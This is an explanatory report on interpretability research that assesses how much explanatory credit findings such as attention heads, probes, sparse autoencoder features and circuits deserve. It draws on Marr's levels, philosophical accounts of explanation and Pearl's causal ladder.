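# Explanatory Credit for Interpretability Findings About Large Neural Networks

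## What an interpretability finding is and what it can be credited with

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside neural networks to explain their behaviour. Engineers design the process that trains a network, and the network's capabilities come from that training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers therefore examine the insides of trained networks and report findings such as a neuron that responds to curves in pictures, a pattern of activity that differs between true and false sentences, or a handful of components that together complete a repeated phrase. The finding itself is often clearer than how much of the network's behaviour it explains.

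### Networks, transformers and their parts

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a picture or text, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the unit's *activation* on that input. A layer computes its activations as $h' = f(Wh + b)$, where $h$ holds the activations from the layer before, $W$ and $b$ hold the learned weights, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over a huge number of examples until the outputs are good enough. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

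Nearly all large language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, or words and fragments of words. One common tokenizer, for example, cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a layer of neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 of these blocks. The last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

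The vector at each token position is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, computes an output from them and adds that output back to the stream. The stream itself does no processing. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

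An *attention head* moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and at position $i$ a head computes

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head takes from each position; the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and in what form it writes it down. The standard example is the *induction head*, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate with the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word that came next, and raises the probability of "sat".

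*Neurons* in a transformer are the units of the layers that alternate with the attention layers. At each position, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries there, applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that activation back to the stream. Each such layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and many of those neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated (*polysemanticity*). Heads and neurons all add to the same sum, but the size of a part's addition is not a reliable measure of its share of the output, because later layers respond to the sum nonlinearly and the effect of one part can depend on what the others have added.

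### What researchers find, and how they test it

Most findings concern features or circuits, the two terms central to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), which studies image models. A *feature* is a direction in a network's activations (a particular weighted combination of neurons), or a larger subspace, that researchers take to represent something. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, a family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that carries out a particular computation. In InceptionV1, features for wheels and windows combine into a feature for cars. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the network as a graph and defines a circuit more strictly, as the *minimal* subgraph responsible for a task. Under that definition, calling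 something a circuit implies that the rest of the network does not matter for the task.

Some methods only read activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether they carry some piece of information. Keller and Eisenmann's example comes from Bürger and colleagues, whose probe told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the small language model Llama-3-8B. A *sparse autoencoder* does without such labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and rewrites each activation vector as

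$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

with nearly all the coefficients $f_i$ at zero on any one input. The hope is that each direction in the dictionary will have a single meaning. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, mention sparse-autoencoder features that researchers can manipulate to produce role-playing.

Other methods interfere with the network. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. A researcher might ablate a suspected induction head and check whether the model still completes repeated phrases.

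*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and the model outputs "Berlin". Finally, the researcher runs the Germany prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information the model uses to produce its answer.

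*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, such as a direction for honesty to make the answers more honest. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering mainly to validate a geometric structure it had already identified, rather than to control the model.

### Explanatory credit

In this report, *explanatory credit* means how much of a behaviour people take a finding to explain, and which component, mechanism or general pattern they attribute the explanation to. It is not a settled technical term. Assigning credit also requires specifying exactly what the finding explains.

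Keller and Eisenmann report a result about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, which was asked to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Researchers traced how the model's active features fed into one another and found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The *explanandum*, the precise thing to be explained, might be this one answer, the model's way of handling two-step questions in general, or even the ability of language models to reason with symbols. Keller and Eisenmann offer the tracing as an explanation of the last of these. That is generous, because a trace of one prompt is direct evidence about that prompt, and the broader claims need many more traces.

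Even once the explanandum is fixed, a finding may cover only part of it. The tracing method leaves some features without an interpretation, and Keller and Eisenmann acknowledge that it works only for some types of prompts. The truth probe's 94% measures how well the probe does, not a share of anything the language model does. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

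Credit for explaining a behavior may belong to a single component, a circuit, or a more general pattern. When a model completes a repeated phrase, a circuit across two layers is a better candidate than the induction head alone, because the head depends on information that an earlier layer has placed in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. If the same arrangement appears in many models, part of the credit may belong to an *explanatory pattern*, a general form of explanation meant to cover many findings. Superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons, is one such pattern.

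### Marr's three levels

Two people can agree on all of this and still misunderstand each other because they are explaining at different levels. The computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The *computational* level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds, so it maps the pair (3, 4) to 7. However the numbers are written, their order and grouping do not affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that cancels it. Marr explained that the register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers' expectations about the bill define addition. They expect that buying nothing should cost nothing, that the order of the goods and their division into piles should not affect the bill, and that returning an item should cancel its price.

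At the *algorithmic* level the question is how. One has to choose a representation, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The *implementation* level is about the physical parts. A child with a pencil and the transistors in a cash register may follow the same algorithm with nothing physical in common. (An earlier scheme by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with a separate one for mechanisms between algorithm and hardware.)

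Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena are explained at just one or two of them. Afterimages are explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of vision. But when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip back and forth, few people would accept an explanation that left out the two possible three-dimensional interpretations, however much neural detail it included.

For a trained network the scheme is close to empty until somebody has interpreted the activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the point that one could otherwise only name the vectors as the representations and the whole calculation as the algorithm. Addition again shows the difference. Researchers studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour dial. A person might do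 this with ordinary carrying. The network, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Roughly, it treats a number $a$ as an angle $2\pi k a/p$, where $p$ is the number at which sums wrap round and $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then gets the angle of the sum from identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

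The person and the network solve the same problem by different algorithms. Which neurons and heads represent the cosines is a separate question, about implementation.

Writers disagree about where interpretability findings sit in this scheme. Ku and colleagues put circuits, sparse autoencoders and activation patching at the implementation level, though they remark that neural networks blur the line between that level and the algorithmic one. Millière and Buckner assign mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, to the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann place single neurons at the implementation level and circuits at the algorithmic level. These views conflict less than they seem to, since a good description of a circuit names the parts and gives the procedure they carry out. But the disagreement does bear on credit. *Uncovering a Universal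 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one abstract solution behind networks whose circuits behave differently. A circuit from one of those networks could explain very well how that network adds but reveal little about how the others do it.

### Bottom-up and top-down

In *bottom-up explanation*, researchers start at the implementation level. They identify components, work out what each one does and how they combine, and use this to explain the algorithm and the behaviour. In *top-down explanation*, they start from a behaviour, or from a hypothesis about what the whole model computes, and look for the internal structure that implements it.

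Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between work that "identifies the roles of network components" and work that "identifies network components for given roles". Their method for the first kind is to break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which popularized the top-down label for language models, starts instead with concepts such as truthfulness and functions such as lying. It looks for the representations that correspond to them, then uses those representations to control the model.

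Marr argued against a purely bottom-up programme. He compared researchers who look only at neurons to explain perception with someone who examines nothing but feathers to explain how birds fly. The shape of a feather makes sense only once we understand aerodynamics. Modular addition shows the opposite risk, that of assuming the algorithm in advance, and Sharkey and colleagues use it to argue for reverse engineering. Someone who assumed the network adds the way we learn to in school, and searched it for a carried digit, would have been looking for the wrong thing.

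The literature uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" inconsistently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe all mechanistic methods as top-down because they are meant to uncover what lies behind a model's input-output behaviour, whereas *UniCog* (2026) classifies mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies both terms to sparse autoencoders, using bottom-up for inferring the meaning of a given feature and top-down for finding the features that correspond to a given concept. The same method can therefore be used in either direction. Patching is top-down when a researcher starts from the model's knowledge of capitals and looks for the components behind it, and bottom-up when the researcher starts from a particular head and wants to know what it does.

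## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

It can be hard to tell whether a finding explains a behaviour or only describes something that accompanies it. Philosophers of science were debating this distinction long before interpretability research began, and their best-known accounts disagree about how much explanatory credit the same finding deserves.

One example can illustrate all of them. Given the text "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", a language model predicts "Anna". At the last position, one attention head puts most of its attention on the word "Anna" and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises that name's score. Researchers have found heads like this in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The finding is that this head copies a name, and the explanandum is that the model answers "Anna" rather than "Tom".

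### Derivation from laws

The modern debate goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They start with a mercury thermometer that somebody plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms up too, and it expands more than glass does. This account contains statements of particular conditions $C$ (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) and general laws $L$ (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together they entail the sentence $E$ that describes what happened:

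$$\frac{C_1,\dots,C_k \qquad L_1,\dots,L_r}{E}$$

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement to be explained, $E$, must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the laws among those premises, and the premises must be testable and true. They required truth rather than high confirmation because otherwise an explanation could be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next. They also held that explanation and prediction have the same form. For example, a full explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer briefly drops when it is put in hot water would have let someone predict the drop.

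For the attention head, the conditions would be the prompt and the model's weights, and the law would be something like "whenever this head attends to a name, the score of that name rises". These imply that Anna's score rises, but not that the model answers "Anna", because other components also add to the scores. The head therefore earns credit for one premise of a longer derivation. A law that covers a single part of a single model is also odd. And if the equations of the layers count as laws, anyone can derive the exact output by working through the whole network on paper. That derivation would earn more credit than the head, even though it wouldn't help most people understand the output.

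Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), reviews the standard objections to Hempel. One can derive the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, the sun's elevation and the laws of light. One can also derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, someone who knows the head's weights may be able to work out from its output which name was in the prompt, but the output does not explain the prompt. Another objection is that a derivation can rely on something irrelevant. All table salt "hexed" by a magician dissolves in water, but the hex does not explain why. A third objection concerns a mayor with paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. The syphilis explains the paresis even though few untreated patients develop it, so no argument could have shown that the mayor would probably get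 it. A feature that helps cause a rare failure in a model may deserve credit on the same grounds.

### Unification

Kitcher first proposed in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) that a derivation explains if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies everything the scientific community accepts. He calls this set the explanatory store. Whether a derivation explains therefore cannot be judged from the derivation alone. This account gives the most guidance on when a general pattern deserves credit.

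The basic unit of the account is the *argument pattern*. It consists of sentences with some words replaced by dummy letters, instructions for filling in the letters, and a classification of which sentences are premises and how the others follow. Kitcher's main example comes from genetics. In the earliest version, a gene has two variants, $A$ and $a$, with $A$ dominant. Individuals with $AA$ or $Aa$ have trait $P$, individuals with $aa$ have trait $P'$, and a parent passes on each of its two variants with probability ½. One derives the expected mix of traits among the offspring from these premises and the parents' genes, and the same pattern works for many other traits.

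A set of patterns unifies better when it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more *stringent* patterns, meaning ones that more tightly restrict what can fit them. Stringency is needed to rule out patterns such as "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement. This single pattern yields every conclusion, but it explains nothing because it does not restrict what can fit it. A pattern so strict that only one derivation fits it is no use either. Kitcher does not say how to weigh the three criteria against one another. He hopes that when two rival systems have different merits, somebody can find a third that combines them, but he admits that he does not know whether this is true.

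The name-copying head would fit a pattern like this:

1. Head $H$ gives nearly all its attention to an earlier position that holds token $t$.
2. The matrices of $H$ turn the vector for $t$ into an output that raises the score of $t$.
3. No later component cancels the effect.
4. Therefore the score of $t$ rises.

One can check the second premise by calculation. When the attention weight on position $j$ is close to 1, the head's output is roughly $W_O W_V x_j$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its direct contribution to the score of $t$ is $u_t \cdot W_O W_V x_j$, where $u_t$ is the vector that the model's last step uses to score $t$. Many heads fail this test, so the pattern is reasonably stringent. It also covers the copying step in an induction head, whatever the copied word is. The pattern "some component does something that favours the right answer" is much less stringent, because it fits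 every correct answer of every model.

On Kitcher's account, then, most of the credit goes to the copying pattern, and the head shares in it as one instance. A pattern used for only one head deserves very little credit so far. His *completeness* requirement also rules out using a pattern selectively. Someone who explains the path of Mars with a pattern cannot reject a sound derivation of the path of Venus that fits the same pattern. Likewise, a researcher who explains one neuron's mixed responses by superposition has to accept that explanation wherever its premises hold.

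The obvious trick is to join two patterns and count them as one. Somebody might say, for example, that salt dissolves because it is "either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride". Kitcher blocks this by requiring patterns to use only *projectable* predicates, ones that scientists would be willing to extend from known cases to new ones. With that rule in place, the hexing pattern is redundant, because chemistry has to explain unhexed salt anyway and its pattern already covers hexed salt. Explaining a tower's height by its shadow fails for a similar reason. We explain the sizes of towers, organisms and mountain ranges by how they formed and what has happened to them since, whereas a pattern that derives heights from shadows fails for anything in the dark. The same problem can arise in interpretability, where "this neuron responds to cats or to the fronts of cars" is one sentence but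 may well be two findings.

Genetics also shows how an explanatory pattern can change and keep its credit. Thomas Hunt Morgan's school dropped the rule that genes at different places are inherited independently, and added a slot for the probability that two genes are inherited together. Earlier geneticists had assumed which genes produce which traits, and molecular biologists later derived this from facts about DNA and proteins. Hardly any universal laws about genes remained by then, but the explanations were better than ever. An account of the circuit that makes the head attend to the right name would extend the copying pattern in the same way, because premise 1 above could then be derived.

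Kitcher even thinks that we use general patterns to identify mechanisms. Because their outer electron shells are full, noble gases do not form compounds. The full shells are part of the causal history each time a noble gas fails to react, but so are many other things. He argues that we single out the shells by using a general theory of how elements combine. He calls this approach "top down", meaning that the explanation starts with theory and moves from there to particular causes.

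This is the most disputed part of his view. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992) argues that unification cannot account for the direction of explanation, and so fails much as Hempel's model did. The problem is clear in neural networks. When the activations preserve enough of the prompt to recover it, derivations from activations to prompts are as numerous and as strict as those from prompts to activations. Only causation seems to make the forward derivations explanatory. Unification is more convincing as a way of choosing among causal explanations than as a replacement for causation.

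### Mechanisms and interventions

Two other accounts focus on causes. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to an end state. On this account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions, preferring descriptions that match how scientists talk.

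The head is an entity and copying is its activity. The organization still has to be explained, because both "Anna" and "Tom" appear in the prompt and something has to direct the head's attention to the name that occurs only once. If the researcher does not know what does this, the account is missing a central part, and Machamer and colleagues would call it a *mechanism sketch*. The mechanism as a whole would get credit for the answer, and the head would get credit as one part of it. Unlike Kitcher, a mechanist has no reason to give the head less credit because it appears in only one model.

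James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) instead proposes that $X$ explains $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. An intervention is a change to $X$ that can affect $Y$ only through $X$. The relation must also hold over some range of interventions, but it need not be a universal law. An explanation is better the more it shows about what would have happened had things been different. On this account, the length of a tower's shadow does not explain the tower's height, because using a lamp to lengthen the shadow does not make the tower any taller.

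Activation patching tests the head by replacing its output with the output it produces on a prompt about Maria. If the model then answers "Maria", the head gets credit for which name the model outputs. This claim is about intervention, which is the second step on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, above observation. If the swap works for names but fails for cities, the head gets credit only for names. Woodward's account would give the head this credit without requiring a law, a wider pattern or a complete mechanism.

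Kitcher raised the difficulty for causal accounts that scientists choose their controls by relying on what they already know about causes. Suppose two billiard balls collide, and so do their shadows. To test whether the meeting of the shadows changes one shadow's course, scientists have to know to remove the other shadow and leave the balls alone. Woodward accepts this reliance on causal knowledge, since he does not try to define causation in non-causal terms. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty with less background knowledge to draw on. They have to decide whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or a value from another prompt without knowing which of these leaves everything else as it should be.

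### Applying the accounts to neural networks

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What Is Interpretability?* (2020) that neural networks need no special theory of explanation, because four standard accounts, including Hempel's and the mechanistic one, apply to networks as they do to anything else. A complex explanation is hard to follow but is still an explanation. *Interpretation*, for them, is the further step of turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. On this view, the million-line calculation of "Anna" would be a good explanation that needs interpretation.

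Kästner and Crook set a higher standard in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They want researchers to uncover a trained system's functional organization with the coordinated strategies that life scientists use. They object that much research on explainable AI divides the problem into separate pieces and never shows how the system works as a whole. Identifying the name-copying head only begins to meet their standard.

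The most detailed proposal is from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define the field as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: they concern the network itself, rather than the wider system of prompts, sampling and tools around it. Reading a chatbot's written-out reasoning does not qualify.
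- *Ontic*: they refer to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, which pushed the pen" gives a causal chain, but there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: they go step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

The head does well on three of these conditions. It is certainly a real part of the model, whereas the reality of features is less certain, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to the subatomic particles that physicists posit without seeing. The head falls short on the causal-mechanistic condition, for the same reason that it was only a sketch. That condition also excludes explanations that only cite a general law, such as "the rod expands because metals expand when heated". A general pattern like superposition therefore cannot qualify until somebody shows how it operates in the network being explained.

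The definition rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network that generalizes contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. They argue that training data reflect regularities in the world and that a network can do well on new data only by learning them, so its computations over learned representations are the explanation a researcher should extract. A pattern of activations counts as a representation only if it carries information about something, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be made to misrepresent. The Maria patch is relevant to all three conditions. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. Matching only the outputs is *behavioural* faithfulness.

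This view gives interpretability a target and rules out stories that happen to fit the outputs. But it is too permissive, because a complete copy of the network would be perfectly faithful. It also uses the word "explanation" too broadly. A swinging pendulum follows a law that compresses its whole motion into one equation, but few people would say that the pendulum contains an explanation. The best reply is that a network, unlike a pendulum, has representations that can be wrong.

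Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is also unique, adapting a well-known argument for scientific realism. The argument is that it would be a miracle if a theory kept predicting new facts correctly without being roughly true. They apply it first to the network and then to the researcher's account of the network. But their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), opens with a case that counts against this argument. Two research groups studying the same algorithmic task gave explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other. At least one must be wrong, so an explanation can do well on the available tests and still be false.

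### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* therefore proposes choosing between valid explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. *Accuracy* is the probability $P(x\mid E)$ that explanation $E$ gives to the data already in hand, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to data that come later. *Simplicity* can mean few entities, a short description or a short program. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would increase $\log P(x\mid E)-k(E)$, which balances accuracy against complexity $k$. An explanation is *nomological* if it appeals to general laws or principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important of these virtues.

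They also divide the logarithm of accuracy in two:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)=\sum_i \log P(x_i\mid E)+\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

The first term measures how well $E$ explains each observation separately. The second, *co-explanation*, measures how much connecting the observations adds to the explanation. *Unification* is the average of co-explanation over all the data one might have seen. Suppose a model answers ten name prompts correctly, and on one account a single head handles all ten. There is an even chance that the head copies names, in which case the model gets all ten right; otherwise it gets all ten wrong. Each correct answer has probability ½, and so does getting all ten right, so the second term is $\log_2(2^{-1}/2^{-10})=9$ bits. It would be zero if ten unrelated mechanisms produced the answers.

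This resembles Kitcher's view only while the predictions are uncertain. If the researcher establishes that the head does copy, and the account predicts every answer with certainty, then every probability is 1 and the second term falls to zero, although the same head still explains all ten answers. The formula measures whether the predictions depend on one another. Kitcher counted how few patterns yield them, which is the better guide to whether a general pattern deserves credit.

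The verdicts on current methods do not depend much on the formula. Grouping a model's inputs or activations into clusters gives a simple and testable summary, but not a causal explanation. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and falsifiability, and they get some credit for explaining many activations with one dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that they are too easy to vary, because some features make little difference to what the model does next and a researcher can always enlarge the dictionary when the fit is poor. They think it helps to measure simplicity by description length instead of by the number of active features. Circuits are falsifiable and do well under interventions, but they score poorly on unification because researchers usually study one circuit at a time, give no preference to explanations of related tasks that share parts, and have few principles for predicting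 which circuits to expect.

*Compact proofs* get the highest ratings. In this method, a researcher turns an explanation into a program that returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the tightest guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computation, while a good explanation gives one nearly as tight with far less. Nobody yet knows how to do this usefully for much larger models. Ayonrinde has worked on description length and Jaburi on compact proofs, and they favour both methods here. Their ratings also concern what counts in an explanation's favour under each method, so a particular circuit may unify a great deal even if circuit research in general does not require it. Their own example of a part that explains several things at once is induction heads, which models reuse for many tasks.

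### When two explanations each win

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, in *Dissecting Explanatory Power* (2010), give reasons to doubt that the virtues of an explanation can be added up, even with care. Like Woodward, they tie explanatory power to the what-if questions that an explanation lets people answer, and they distinguish five dimensions. *Non-sensitivity* is how far background conditions can change before the explanation fails. *Precision* is how finely it specifies the explanandum. *Factual accuracy* is how little it idealizes or leaves out. *Integration* is how well it connects with other knowledge, and *cognitive salience* is how easily people can follow it and draw conclusions from it. Improving an explanation on one dimension often makes it worse on another.

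Suppose one researcher explains the answer "Anna" with the general copying pattern, and another gives a full circuit for this model, with the measured contribution of every head. The pattern still holds when the names change, and perhaps when the model does. It also fits what people know about induction heads and takes a minute to explain. The circuit can explain why Anna's score exceeded Tom's by, say, 3.1 rather than 2.5, and it includes the heads that worked against the right answer. A developer who wants to predict what the next model will do should prefer the pattern, while someone who has to repair the current model needs the circuit. The two explanations also have slightly different explananda, since "why Anna rather than Tom?" is a coarser question than "why by 3.1?"

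### What would refute explanatory optimism

All of this assumes that there is something in the network for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The strong form says that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form says this of most important behaviour. The principle may fail if a model relies on *alien concepts*, which nobody can translate into human terms, however much time and help they have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, but call for others to formalize and prove it. They say that a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers consider changing direction.

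As it stands, the principle is very difficult to refute. If a team spends ten years on a concept and fails, a defender can say that it needed longer, that the concept was not important, or that the model belongs to a different complexity class, which nobody has defined. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own standards, that makes the principle too easy to vary. It would also be hard to prove mathematically that the shortest adequate description of some behaviour is too long for any person to take in, because Gregory Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms can prove such lower bounds only up to a fixed limit. It is more realistic to hope for bounds on one restricted kind of explanation at a time.

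A fair test has to set its terms in advance. Researchers would choose a concept that a model demonstrably uses, as judged by the three conditions for representation, and decide how accurate an explanation must be and how much time and help people may have. They would then teach the concept to experts and ask them to predict what the model does on new inputs and under new interventions. If the experts learned comparable human concepts but kept failing on this one, with every form of explanation anyone could devise, that would count against the strong principle. The weak principle would fail if the same happened for most of a model's important concepts. Schut and colleagues did something like the teaching part of this test in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and four grandmasters got better at solving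 positions that illustrated them. This is encouraging for the weak principle, though learning to find good moves falls short of understanding how AlphaZero computes them.

Not every finding depends on the principle, either. If half of a model's concepts were alien, Kästner and Crook could no longer hope to understand the system as a whole. But the Maria patch would still change the answer, and we could give the head as much explanatory credit for that as before.

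## What the evidence supports: correlation, intervention and rival explanations

Swapping the name-copying head's output changed the model's answer, which justifies giving the head some credit for that answer. Observing only that the head attends to "Anna" whenever the model answers "Anna" would have been much weaker evidence. Neither result rules out that another part of the model also copies the name. How much credit to give a finding therefore depends on the kind of evidence for it and on how many other explanations fit that evidence equally well.

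### Pearl's ladder

Pearl's ladder sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to interpretability and argue that evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. One of their examples is refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, such as one for help with a crime. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one layer's activations along which refused requests score higher than answered ones. Let $h$ be a request's score, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers.

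*Association* means that the score helps to predict refusal:

$$p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$$

Suppose a model refuses 10% of all requests but 90% of those with a high score, where the score is computed from one layer's activations. The researcher can then claim that refusal is *decodable* from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect that a request mentions a weapon, which could both raise the score and, by a separate route, lead to refusal. The score would then predict refusals well without helping to cause them.

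For *intervention*, the researcher sets the score to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl marks such a change with the word "do":

$$p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))\neq p(y)$$

In the weapon example, the two sides would be equal because the score has no effect on the answer. If the two sides differ, changing the score at this layer changes how often the model refuses on prompts like those tested. The model might still have other mechanisms for refusal, and the effect might not hold for new kinds of requests.

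A *counterfactual* is about a single run. Suppose the model complied with a harmful request $x_0$. Would it have refused if the score had been $\tilde h$ instead?

$$y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)=1$$

A counterfactual claim about a single run, if true, explains one answer but doesn't establish how the model handles other requests. Pearl's method evaluates such a claim in three steps: inferring from the observed run any unrecorded factors that shaped it, changing the variable, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

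That seems too strict for the simplest cases. A researcher can run the same network again on the same prompt with the same random seed and change one activation, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The researcher therefore has no unrecorded factors to infer. The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness rather than a list of numbers, because the researcher then has to decide which other concepts stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues' own list of open questions includes when patching amounts to counterfactual reasoning.

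Most interpretability methods provide evidence from the two lower rungs. The table applies the classification to refusal.

| Method | Possible result | Rung | Stronger claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A classifier predicts refusals from the activations | Association | The model uses this information when it refuses |
| Sparse autoencoder | One learned feature is active mainly on refused requests | Association | This feature is one of the model's own basic units |
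| Automatic feature label | The label "harmful request" predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association | The feature stands for harmfulness |
| Circuit discovery | Ablating a set of components changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts | Intervention | This is the only circuit behind refusal |

Sparse autoencoders provide the weakest level of evidence because they are trained only to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from a few features, and many different dictionaries can do that. An automatic label comes from a second language model, which reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. If a researcher then ablates or steers the feature, the result is evidence about an intervention.

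Joshi and colleagues also checked how often researchers claim more than their methods support. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. It rated 53.5% of the claims as using wording from a higher rung than the methods supported, typically by calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit" or writing that a model "encodes" something. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere. Seven language models then repeated the ratings and agreed only moderately. The ratings took wording at face value, although "the circuit" may just mean the one the researchers found. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. The figure fell to 47.0% when claims that exceeded their evidence only through such conventions were left out. The study is about wording, and a finding can be sound even if its description is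 too strong.

### Presence, use, role and organization

Inferring a mechanism from an intervention is a large step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into smaller steps and draws on neuroscience, where researchers ran into the same problems earlier.

A network can contain information that it does not use. Neuroscientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on that property. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove or alter it and check whether later computations change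 as expected.

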